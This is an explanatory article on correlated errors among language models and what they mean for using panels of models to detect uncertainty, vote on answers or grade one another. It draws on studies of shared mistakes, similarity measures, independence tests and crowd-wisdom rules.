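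Between-model uncertainty can also penalise a model for being better than the others. On GSM8K, Llama was the most accurate of the five, but the measure had an AUROC of only 0.346 for its answers, worse than guessing. The weaker models probably disagreed with many of Llama's correct answers. Across tasks, the measure worked better where the models tended to be right on the same questions (a correlation of 0.72).

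Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their method is weaker on tasks without a unique answer, such as summarising an article.

Two commercial models were also tested on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Total uncertainty scored 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 0.59 and 0.53 for within-model uncertainty. Both models are now well behind the best ones, so these gains may not carry over to current models.

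### Four combinations

Self-consistency and cross-model agreement can each be high or low, and Sun and colleagues give the four combinations labels such as "Multiple reasonable answers exist". Their experiments measured how well the combined score ranked wrong answers, not whether the labels are right. The table lists the conclusion each combination supports and other possible explanations.

| Within each model | Between models | What it supports | What else could explain it |
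|---|---|---|---|
| Answers repeat | Same answer | The answer is well documented | A shared error, a shared reading of an ambiguous query, or a shared habit |
| Answers repeat | Different answers | If only one answer can be right, at least one model is confidently wrong | Each model has settled on a different reading or a different good answer |
| Answers vary | Same mix of answers | The query has several readings or several good answers | All the models are guessing from the same few possibilities |
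| Answers vary | Different mixes | The query is hard, has no answer, or concerns something the models never learned | An open-ended task on which models have different preferences |

Differences in style can also look like disagreement between models. Sun and colleagues note that one model may write longer answers or format them differently, and they suggest extracting the core of each answer before comparing the answers.

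Averages can hide a fact that only one model learned. If one model always gives the same answer and the other three vary, the panel falls into the last row, even though the consistent model may well have learned the answer. We would notice this only by looking at each model's consistency separately. Even then, the consistent model could be repeating an error.

### Agreement on one reading

If every model always gives the same answer, both kinds of uncertainty are zero, whatever the reason for the agreement. This can hide an ambiguity. For example, all four models answered the legal query "What is APA?" with American Psychological Association instead of Administrative Procedure Act. *Epistemic Field Theory* calls this "shared blindness" and reports it in 0.32% of its query groups, or about 11 of 3,432.

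That label is probably misleading, because it implies that the models lacked the knowledge. They had probably all learned about the Administrative Procedure Act, a major and well-documented law that governs how US federal agencies make rules. Their agreement shows which reading is dominant for these models, but the user may have intended a different one.

Asking each model again may not reveal the problem either. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models and found that when both gave the same wrong option on GPQA, on average about 85% of GPT-4.1's samples and 78% of Claude's matched that model's most common answer.

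*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) studied a similar failure in newer models. Contracts and manuals often give a familiar word a special meaning in one place and then use it elsewhere without explanation. For example, one contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list. A model that sees a later clause without the definition may apply the usual, broader meaning.

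In a controlled test, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra was wrong on 36.5% of questions about common words given new meanings, 12.7% of those about invented words, and 4.2% of those about words with their usual meanings.

Checking the answers against a second model's would have missed many of these errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash was also wrong on 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. If the two models' errors were independent, the figure would be 29%. Comparing their answers would have revealed a problem on the other 22%, where DeepSeek was right, but on the 78% it would have helped only if the models had chosen different wrong options. Wu and Xiao acknowledge that some of this overlap may come from questions that were hard for other reasons.

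Disagreement among ten DeepSeek samples was a weak warning sign on the redefined words, with an AUROC of 0.557, and the model's stated confidence did slightly worse than guessing, at 0.463. Language models drafted most of the questions and answer keys, and some of the keys are doubtful. However, removing the faulty questions that Wu and Xiao found barely changed their results.

### Clarifying and rewording

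*Epistemic Field Theory* suggests that a system could detect low agreement, ask the user a clarifying question and then measure agreement again. This would help with Georgia if the models gave different capitals, but not with "What is APA?", where the models agreed perfectly and so the system wouldn't have asked.

Ambiguous wording and missing knowledge look the same when the models agree, but rewording the query can distinguish them. Someone who suspected a problem could ask, "In US administrative law, what is the APA?" If all four models switched to Administrative Procedure Act, that would show that the knowledge was there and the original wording was the problem. If they gave several different answers, missing knowledge would be a better explanation.

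A system can also look for other readings without being prompted by disagreement. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes input clarification ensembling, a method by Hou and colleagues in which a program generates several clarified versions of a query and the model answers each one. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the method uses the same entropy formula, but with different readings of the query in place of different models. Disagreement between the answers to those readings then counts as ambiguity.

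Suppose the program produces a psychological, a legal and a tax version of "What is APA?", and the model answers each one differently and with complete confidence. The entropy of the pooled answers is 1.10 and the average entropy across the versions is 0, so the formula counts all 1.10 as ambiguity. This method needs only one model, and it works even if every model in a panel would have given the same answer to the original query.

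The method can find only readings that the program includes, so it can miss meanings that exist only in a single document. Wu and Xiao gave DeepSeek the correct definitions from the source, and its accuracy on the invented vocabularies rose from 70% to 97%. When DeepSeek wrote the definitions itself, without seeing the source, its accuracy reached only 71%. These definitions corrected 86 errors but turned 79 correct answers into wrong ones. A clarifying question is therefore most useful when it goes to someone who has the missing information. Even the right definition may not be enough. In real contracts, it corrected only about half of the errors made by GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model.

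Rewording can also help when a query is clear. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, found that a model may repeatedly answer one question wrongly, yet answer correctly when another question requires the same fact. They asked several copies of one model varied questions, then let the copies compare and revise their answers. They also tried this on 50 questions that the model couldn't answer. The copies settled on "I don't know" in 54% of cases, never agreed in 36%, and agreed on a wrong answer in the remaining 10%.

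## How independent today's models are

Most uses of a panel rely on separately trained models making different errors. Kim and colleagues tested whether they do, using two public leaderboards that publish every model's answer to every question. The Hugging Face leaderboard gave them 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm leaderboard gave them 71 models, many of them proprietary, and 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

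On Helm, pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On Hugging Face, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how this rate depends on what two models have in common. The last two rows of the table combine several of their coefficients. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.

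| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy from different companies | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |
| Both models one standard deviation less accurate than average | −0.4 points | −8.3 points |

Choosing models from different companies removes only a small part of the dependence. On Helm, two average models from the same company give the same wrong answer 62% of the time when both are wrong, which is 29 points above chance. Taking the second model from another company removes 2 of those 29 points. On Hugging Face, two models with the same company and architecture give the same wrong answer 54% of the time when both are wrong, which is 41 points above chance. Changing the company removes 7 of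 those points, and changing the architecture removes another 8.

The Hugging Face figures need careful interpretation because many of those models were made by individuals who further trained someone else's model. Two hobbyists who both started from Llama count as different companies, so some of the apparent effect of architecture probably comes from having the same base model.

The effect of accuracy is harder to interpret. Better models make fewer mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong may be unusual. Suppose a four-option test contains 20 questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer, because the question is misleading or the answer key is wrong. On all other questions, models that make a mistake pick randomly among the three wrong options. Two weak models both fail on those 20 questions and on 40 ordinary ones, so they give the same wrong answer on about 56% of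 their joint errors. Two strong models both fail on the 20 and on only 5 ordinary ones, so they match on about 87%. Yet on any given question, the strong models' wrong answers are no more likely to match than the weak models' are.

### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two good models often agree simply because both are often right. Their score, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), corrects for this:

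CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is how often two models with these accuracies would agree if their errors fell on random questions and random wrong options. For two models that are right 70% of the time on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

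Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. On both MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, CAPA rose with accuracy.

However, CAPA can rise without any change in which mistakes models make. If two identical models give the right option a probability of 70% and each of the other three 10% on every question, their observed agreement is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52. This equals the expected agreement, so CAPA is 0. If both models instead put all their probability on the same option and were still right 70% of the time, CAPA would be 1. Part of the trend could reflect growing confidence, but not all of it, because Kim and colleagues ignored probabilities and still found more matching among accurate models.

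CAPA also treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose two models always answer the same half of the questions correctly. On the other half, each is right 40% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. They agree 64% of the time and get a CAPA of 0.25, even though their errors on any given question are independent. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Differences in difficulty could still explain some of the similarity at every level of accuracy.

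Similarity already affects how models grade one another. When Qwen2.5-72B judged free-text answers without an answer key, it accepted 71% of those from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

### Newer models from different companies

The models in both studies date from before mid-2025. In June 2026, Chen measured fifteen newer models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of standard tests, failures correlated at 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On MMLU-Pro, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. All fifteen models failed together on about 3% of the questions in each set.

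Kohli found a similarly small difference among the nine models that judged pairs of sentences. The correlation was about 0.05 higher between models from the same company than between models from different companies. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* compared the average errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme questions counted for less, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike.

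One exception appears in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), where errors by a Claude and a Gemini model correlated at only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while eight other models correlated with one another at 0.90 on average. With so few tasks, the true figure for Claude and Gemini could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, still well below the 0.60 that Kohli measured. The studies used different tasks and measures of error, so two companies' models that look independent in one setting may not be independent in another.

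A lower correlation between models' errors doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues read true-or-false verdicts from the internal activations of 15 open models in five families. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

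Their formula shows how this can happen. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other family accepts 26% instead of 20%, the share at the lower correlation rises back to 9.8%.

Models chosen because their outputs look different may also make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scored the diversity of 703 pairs of models and traced 58.6% of the variation in the pairs' ranking to traits of individual models, such as answer length and style. A model that writes unusually long answers looks different from every other model, whether or not it makes different mistakes.

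Highly correlated errors can also make models look less independent than they are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. But even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors, because when an event with a 10% chance happens, all their forecasts will have been too low. The human figures also come from different questions, so the gap between people and models is uncertain.

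### The effective number of models

Researchers often convert such correlations into an effective number of models, as Kohli did for the nine judges. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the errors of n models each have variance v and every pair correlates at ρ, their average has variance v[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The average of m independent models would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

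m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Four models with a correlation ρ of 0.5 count as 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent models. As the number of models n grows, the equivalent number of independent models m approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a very large group counts as no more than two.

| Correlation ρ | 4 models | 20 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

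With Chen's correlations for the mixture of tests, four models from one provider count as about 1.5 independent models, and four from different providers count as about 1.7.

The formula assumes that all the models' errors have the same variance and that the average correlation describes the panel well. Kohli checked the second assumption by using each pair's correlation rather than the average, and got 2.16 effective judges instead of 2.18. The upper limit also assumes that any added model will be as correlated with the panel as the existing members are, but a model with very different training might be less correlated. Differences in difficulty between queries can also make m misleadingly low.

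Because m describes the variance of an average, it can be wrong about other properties of a panel. Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed. Two independent judges of that accuracy, choosing at random between the two wrong labels when they erred, would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed, so "two effective votes" describes the accuracy of the panel's unanimous answers well. It overstates how often the whole panel is wrong, because two such judges would both be wrong on 10.5% of the items, while all nine were wrong on 5.1%.

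Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kind of task. That comparison favours people, because the "correct" label was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

### Similar answers where none is wrong

Models also resemble one another on requests with no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 responses per model and compared the responses' embeddings. In their main analysis of 25 models, the average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar responses to each request came from about eight different models on average. If the models had nothing in common, all 50 would have come from one model.

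In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the models. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief. Pairs that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues reported. If it made no difference which model wrote a response, the 50 most similar responses would come from about 22 models, so eight models is well short of complete mixing.

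Today's models still share some habits. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of the responses used a river. But the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether the models have narrowed the range of human ideas or reproduced it. The researchers ran a small online pilot to collect human answers, but didn't use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

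### Where the dependence comes from

Shared web text is the most obvious cause of shared errors, but there is little direct evidence that it causes them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) cites research that found overlapping training data to be a cause of similarity in models' internal states, which is different from similarity in their mistakes. If companies used much the same text, we would expect their models to make matching errors, but badly written questions would produce matching errors too. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and compare their errors.

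A model trained on another model's outputs could copy its mistakes directly. Jiang and colleagues suggest such training and shared data pipelines as possible reasons why different companies' models are similar, but say that developers' secrecy leaves the cause unclear. Similar causes could explain why the Google and Writer models mentioned earlier almost always chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to avoid this problem, but that doesn't rule out copying between companies.

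Evidence about preference tuning is also indirect. Goel and colleagues found that accuracy and similarity were more strongly linked in instruction-tuned models. This may be because tuning teaches models from different companies the same habits. But tuning can also make models more confident, as Huang and colleagues found for factual questions, and higher confidence alone can raise CAPA, the similarity measure Goel and colleagues used.

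Architecture is measurably associated with shared errors among models on Hugging Face. But Goel and colleagues looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and concluded that changing the architecture might not be enough to increase diversity. Reasoning can also make models less independent. When Kohli told the nine judges to reason step by step, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, perhaps because the models reason in similar ways.

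Models could become more alike if developers all tune towards the same benchmarks, but none of these studies isolates that effect. Faulty answer keys can also make models appear to share errors. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error by only 5.3%. Leaked answers could also distort the results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* removed forecasting questions whose outcomes might have been in the training data, and the average correlation went from 0.77 to 0.78. At least in these two studies, flawed questions don't seem to be the main cause of the models' similarity.

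### Testing whether two models are related

Statistical tests can sometimes reveal a relationship that developers haven't disclosed. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compare two models' weights. Each layer of a network contains thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order. We could swap unit 17 with unit 900, along with their connections, and the model would give the same outputs. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 17 in one has no special relation to unit 17 in the other. If one model is a further-trained copy of the other, most units still match their counterparts. The basic test has three steps:

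1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are.
2. Shuffle the first model's hidden units and measure again, many times.
3. Count how often a shuffled version is at least as similar as the original.

If none of 99 shuffled versions is as similar as the original, the p-value is 1/100. Two independent models would produce such a result 1% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. Their tests worked even for Llemma, a mathematics model which its developers made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. A second test can compare models with different architectures, though it doesn't give exact p-values. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B the developers had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

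These tests define "independent" as having separate random starting weights. Two models would pass even if they were trained on identical text or one was trained on the other's outputs. A detected relationship is strong evidence of common ancestry, but we can learn little from a pass about whether the models share errors. The tests also require the models' weights, which many companies keep private. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests that don't need the second model's weights, but they take substantial resources and can only be run by someone with access to the first model's training data.

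### Converging on the truth or on the same mistakes

Models may also be growing alike because they are getting closer to the truth. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which concerns the lists of numbers a network uses internally to represent its inputs. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it, these representations become more similar as networks grow, even between models of text and models of images, which suggests that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, agreement between strong models would be good evidence that an answer is right, though it would be much weaker evidence if the models instead inherit the same mistakes.

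Researchers disagree about how much models converge. Large models can look similar by chance, partly because researchers often compare many layers and keep the best match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrected for this by comparing the scores with those from randomly shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared after this correction, but larger models still agreed more about which inputs were closest to one another. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove the overall trend, so the broader claim remains open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

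That last question matters most for a panel. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests reading the hypothesis more modestly, as convergence on the structure that generates a model's observations. A language model's observations are mostly human writing, so two models could both learn to represent that writing extremely well and share the writers' errors.

Usama and Chang tested whether models are most alike where they are right. They compared 14 open models on 800 problems, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The average was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved, the opposite of what they had expected. School mathematics was an exception, at 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there may be fewer ways to solve such problems correctly, but they haven't tested this. Untrained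 networks with random weights were also more similar to one another than trained networks were, at 0.864 against 0.612. High similarity can therefore come from architecture alone, so the score is a poor guide to whether models share knowledge.

The models' answers are more informative about their independence than their internal similarity is. If models were only getting closer to the truth, they would agree more often on right answers, but their remaining wrong answers would still be spread across different options. If they were inheriting the same mistakes, their wrong answers would also match more often. Kim and colleagues observed the second pattern, but questions with a tempting wrong option and errors in the answer key could also produce it. To rule those out, researchers could look at the models that get the same question wrong and check whether the accurate ones are more likely to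 choose the same wrong option than the weak ones.

Another good test would be to ask models questions that most written sources get wrong. As the models improved, they would repeat the error less often if they were approaching the truth, and more often if they were only getting better at reproducing those sources.

Both explanations could be partly right. Suppose two weak models are each right 60% of the time and, when both are wrong, give the same answer 45% of the time. Two strong models are each right 85% of the time and, when both are wrong, give the same answer 75% of the time. If each model's chance of being wrong doesn't depend on whether the other is wrong, an answer that both models give is right 83% of the time for the weak pair and 98% for the strong pair. Agreement between the strong models is therefore better evidence that an answer is right, but they disagree on only 25% of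 the questions both get wrong, compared with 55% for the weak models.

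## When consensus is wrong, and attempts to correct it

If every model in a panel has learned the same mistake, asking them again only adds votes for it. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether polling makes answers more truthful on questions whose answers no program can check. They used five open models: a small Gemma model, two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and two Qwen models. They drew 25 answers to each question from each model, then took votes among each model's answers and among all 125.

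Every question had two possible answers. The abstract mentions five benchmarks, but the main results cover four: factual questions (BoolQ), judgements of whether a scenario makes sense (Com2Sense), expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and forecasts of events after the models' training. The table averages the published per-model results.

| Benchmark | Questions | One answer | Majority of 25 answers | Vote weighted by stated confidence |
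|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Com2Sense | 100 | 64% | 46% | 46% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35 | 20% | 19% | 16% |
| Forecasts | 100 | 51% | 50% | 51% |

Voting gave no consistent gain, and pooling all five models didn't change that. But three of the four rows provide little evidence about voting in general. On the forecasts, single answers were no more accurate than chance, so there was no knowledge for a vote to bring out. Humanity's Last Exam admitted questions only after leading models of the time had failed them. A yes-or-no question that passes this filter probably misleads models, which would explain why the models scored far below 50%.

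The Com2Sense row is hard to believe. For a vote to do so much worse than a single answer, the right answer would have to lose narrowly on many questions. Such close votes should often flip when the models answer again, but only 1.5% of them flipped when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues changed the sampling temperature (the amount of randomness). It seems more likely that they scored single answers and votes differently. On the remaining benchmark, BoolQ, voting may have helped slightly. With 100 questions, the 95% interval around each model's accuracy extends 8 to 10 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

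The evidence that the models share errors is stronger. When more than one model failed a problem from MATH, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time, although a mathematics problem has countless possible wrong answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also asked models to choose A, B, C or D in response to each of 10,000 strings of 32 random characters. No choice was right, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. Kappa allows for models that favour one letter, so these models must have reacted to the strings in similar ways. They may, for example, have picked a letter that appeared in the string. Models can therefore give matching answers without sharing any relevant facts, but the experiment doesn't measure how much this contributes to their errors on real questions.

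The models were also better at predicting how the vote would split than at judging whether their answers were right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe this as a gap between social prediction and checking the truth. Predicting the vote may require no special social ability, because if models mostly agree, each can predict the others well from its own answer.

### Why other studies found that agreement helps

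Majority voting can improve answers without a verifier. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) puts the usual gain from voting over one model's samples at 5–20% on GSM8K, StrategyQA and ARC, and Liu's panels also chose better answers by matching them. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say that voting works in mathematics because a verifier can filter out the wrong answers, but that can't be the whole explanation.

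Answer format explains part of the difference. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If the answer is a number and the model's wrong answers are spread evenly over six numbers, each wrong number gets 10% and a large vote will almost certainly be right. If the question is yes-or-no, the one wrong answer gets 60% and a large vote will almost certainly be wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call two-answer questions the most favourable setting for polling, but although these questions make votes easy to count, they prevent wrong answers from scattering.

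Format can't explain everything, though, since StrategyQA also consists of yes-or-no questions. With two options, voting helps if the model favours the correct answer on most of the questions it is unsure about. It plausibly does so when its errors are slips in reasoning, and favours the wrong answer when it has learned a common misconception. Self-consistency also usually samples several written chains of reasoning, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues told the models to reply with one word. Either difference could matter, but none of these studies varied topic, format and amount of reasoning separately.

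Models can agree on a wrong answer even when a logic puzzle has a provably right one. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used the Wason selection task, in which one must choose the cards to turn over to test a rule. On the classic version, groups of reasoning models mostly agreed even when they couldn't see one another's answers, perhaps because they had memorized the published solution. On a disguised version with the same logic, agreement was nearly total, but mostly on wrong answers.

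Whether voting appears to help also depends on the baseline. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) compared a majority vote of three small models with a randomly chosen member and with the best member. On four benchmarks, the vote was 6 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the random member and 3 to 5 points less accurate than the best one. On one of these benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the vote scored 42% and the random member 35%. These figures need caution because the paper reports using 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817, and describes a case in which two models outperformed a larger group, although the panel had only three members.

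The conflicting results in forecasting may come from differences in the models used or in the form of their answers. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. On 94 questions settled after all the models had been trained, a learned combination of their forecasts was more accurate than any single model or any simple average. Douven also describes the experiment in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), where the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. That experiment used only 31 questions, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

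The studies also have different aims. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues examined whether a vote chooses better answers, while Hamidieh and colleagues and *Epistemic Field Theory* examined whether disagreement identifies risky ones. Suppose a model always repeats its answer on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 54 of them. On the other 40, it is equally likely to answer yes or no. A single answer is right 74% of the time on average, and so is a majority vote, because voting can't improve on an even split. But consistency separates answers that are 90% likely to be right from those that are 50% likely, with an AUROC of 0.75. A user who checks the 40 inconsistent answers would find, on average, 20 of the 26 errors.

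The negative result about voting is therefore compatible with the positive results about flagging. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, apparently a later version of the same study, accepts that agreement may still be a useful warning sign that a question needs extra checking.

Consensus can also improve an answer by removing parts of it. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) aligned several responses from one model and combined them into a single response. In short biographies, this raised the share of true claims by up to 31% over an average response. Invented details can differ from one response to the next, which makes them easier to identify than a wrong yes-or-no answer. But a false detail that appears in every response would remain in the combined one.

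### Answers more popular than predicted

A majority vote can be wrong even when some people in the group know the answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Its rule chooses the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

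Their example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but many people answer yes because Philadelphia is the famous city. Prelec and colleagues imagine that two-thirds of people vote yes in the real world, and that 20 in 21 would vote yes if Philadelphia really were the capital. The voters know both of these figures but not which world they are in. At first, they all put the probability that Philadelphia is the capital at 7/12. The rule then works as follows:

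1. Each voter treats their own opinion as evidence. By Bayes' rule, a yes voter now gives Philadelphia a probability of 2/3 and a no voter gives it 1/6.
2. A yes voter predicts a yes share of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or about 86%.
3. A no voter predicts 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7, or about 71%.
4. Two-thirds of the voters predict 86% and one-third predict 71%, so the average prediction is 81%.
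5. The actual yes share is 67%. "Yes" is less popular than predicted and "no" is more popular, so the rule correctly chooses no.

Prelec and colleagues compare this with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
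| Average predicted yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and the confidence are identical for the two questions, but the right answers are different, so no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. The predictions add information about how people would have voted if the other answer were true.

In practice, the rule relies on a minority who know the truth and foresee that most others will get it wrong. The mathematical model requires somewhat less, since its no voters are only 83% sure, but voters must still know roughly how popular each answer would be in each world. The economist Aurelien Baillon points out in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* that if all voters predict an even split, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote.

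With human respondents, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted close votes. Prelec and colleagues add that the answer that best fits the available evidence may still be wrong if that evidence is misleading.

### The rule applied to language models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also asked their models to predict the vote. Within single models, the surprisingly popular answer was right about as often as the majority answer. Averaged over the models, the two rules scored within half a percentage point of each other on three of the benchmarks, while on Com2Sense the surprisingly popular rule scored 50% and the majority rule 46%. (In an appendix, they report large gains from the surprisingly popular rule on Humanity's Last Exam, but the paper's results show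 none.) The similarity is unsurprising because all 25 samples from a model come from the same weights, so no minority of samples has information that the rest lack.

A panel of different models could contain such a minority, but the surprisingly popular rule didn't reliably help there either. On Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule tends to select wrong answers on such questions. But reversing single answers would have done just as well, since they were right only 20% of the time on average.

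*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) estimated predictions from how often each pair of models had given matching answers to other questions, instead of asking the models for them. With these estimates, the rule can reject a correct answer because the good models' agreement was predictable. Suppose two models always answer yes-or-no questions correctly and two answer by coin toss. On one question, the good models correctly answer yes and the other two answer no. Because the good models have always matched each other, each one's yes is largely expected, and the predictions add up to 2.33 yes votes. Only two models answered yes, so the rule wrongly chooses no.

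Ai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this version of the rule gives the right answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does. Their main proof assumes that models err independently given the true answer, which rules out the shared misconceptions that Prelec and colleagues designed the rule to overcome. The predictions also come from each model's general record, whereas a person who foresees the Philadelphia mistake knows something about that question.

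They also use the pattern of matches to estimate how accurate each model is, without an answer key, and then weight its vote. With K options and independent errors, the best weight for a model with accuracy x is

log[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)].

On four-option questions, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 1.5. Two of the weaker models have a combined weight of 3.0, so they can't outvote the stronger one. With four fairly strong models, the weights raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points over a majority vote on three datasets. On MMLU questions where at least two of the models had chosen the same wrong option, the weights raised accuracy from 17% to 25%.

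The weights add information about which models tend to be reliable. But Ai and colleagues infer reliability from matching answers, so a model could also get a high weight by sharing the others' mistakes. The weights and the surprisingly popular rule can recover a correct minority answer, but neither can overturn a unanimous one, so they can't reduce the shared-error floor. If every model answers yes, the yes share is 100%, and no prediction can be higher than that.

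### Rewarding answers that help to predict others

A related idea, *peer prediction*, uses other people's answers to reward honesty when nobody can check the truth. In the original 2005 version, a respondent's reward depends on how well their answer predicts the answer of a randomly chosen peer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains two weaknesses. The method rewards honesty only if respondents' answers are related to one another. Honest reporting is also only one of the stable outcomes, because respondents may earn as much if they all give uninformative answers.

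Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the method to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another model's answer. The second model's score is

log P(target answer | source answer) − log P(target answer).

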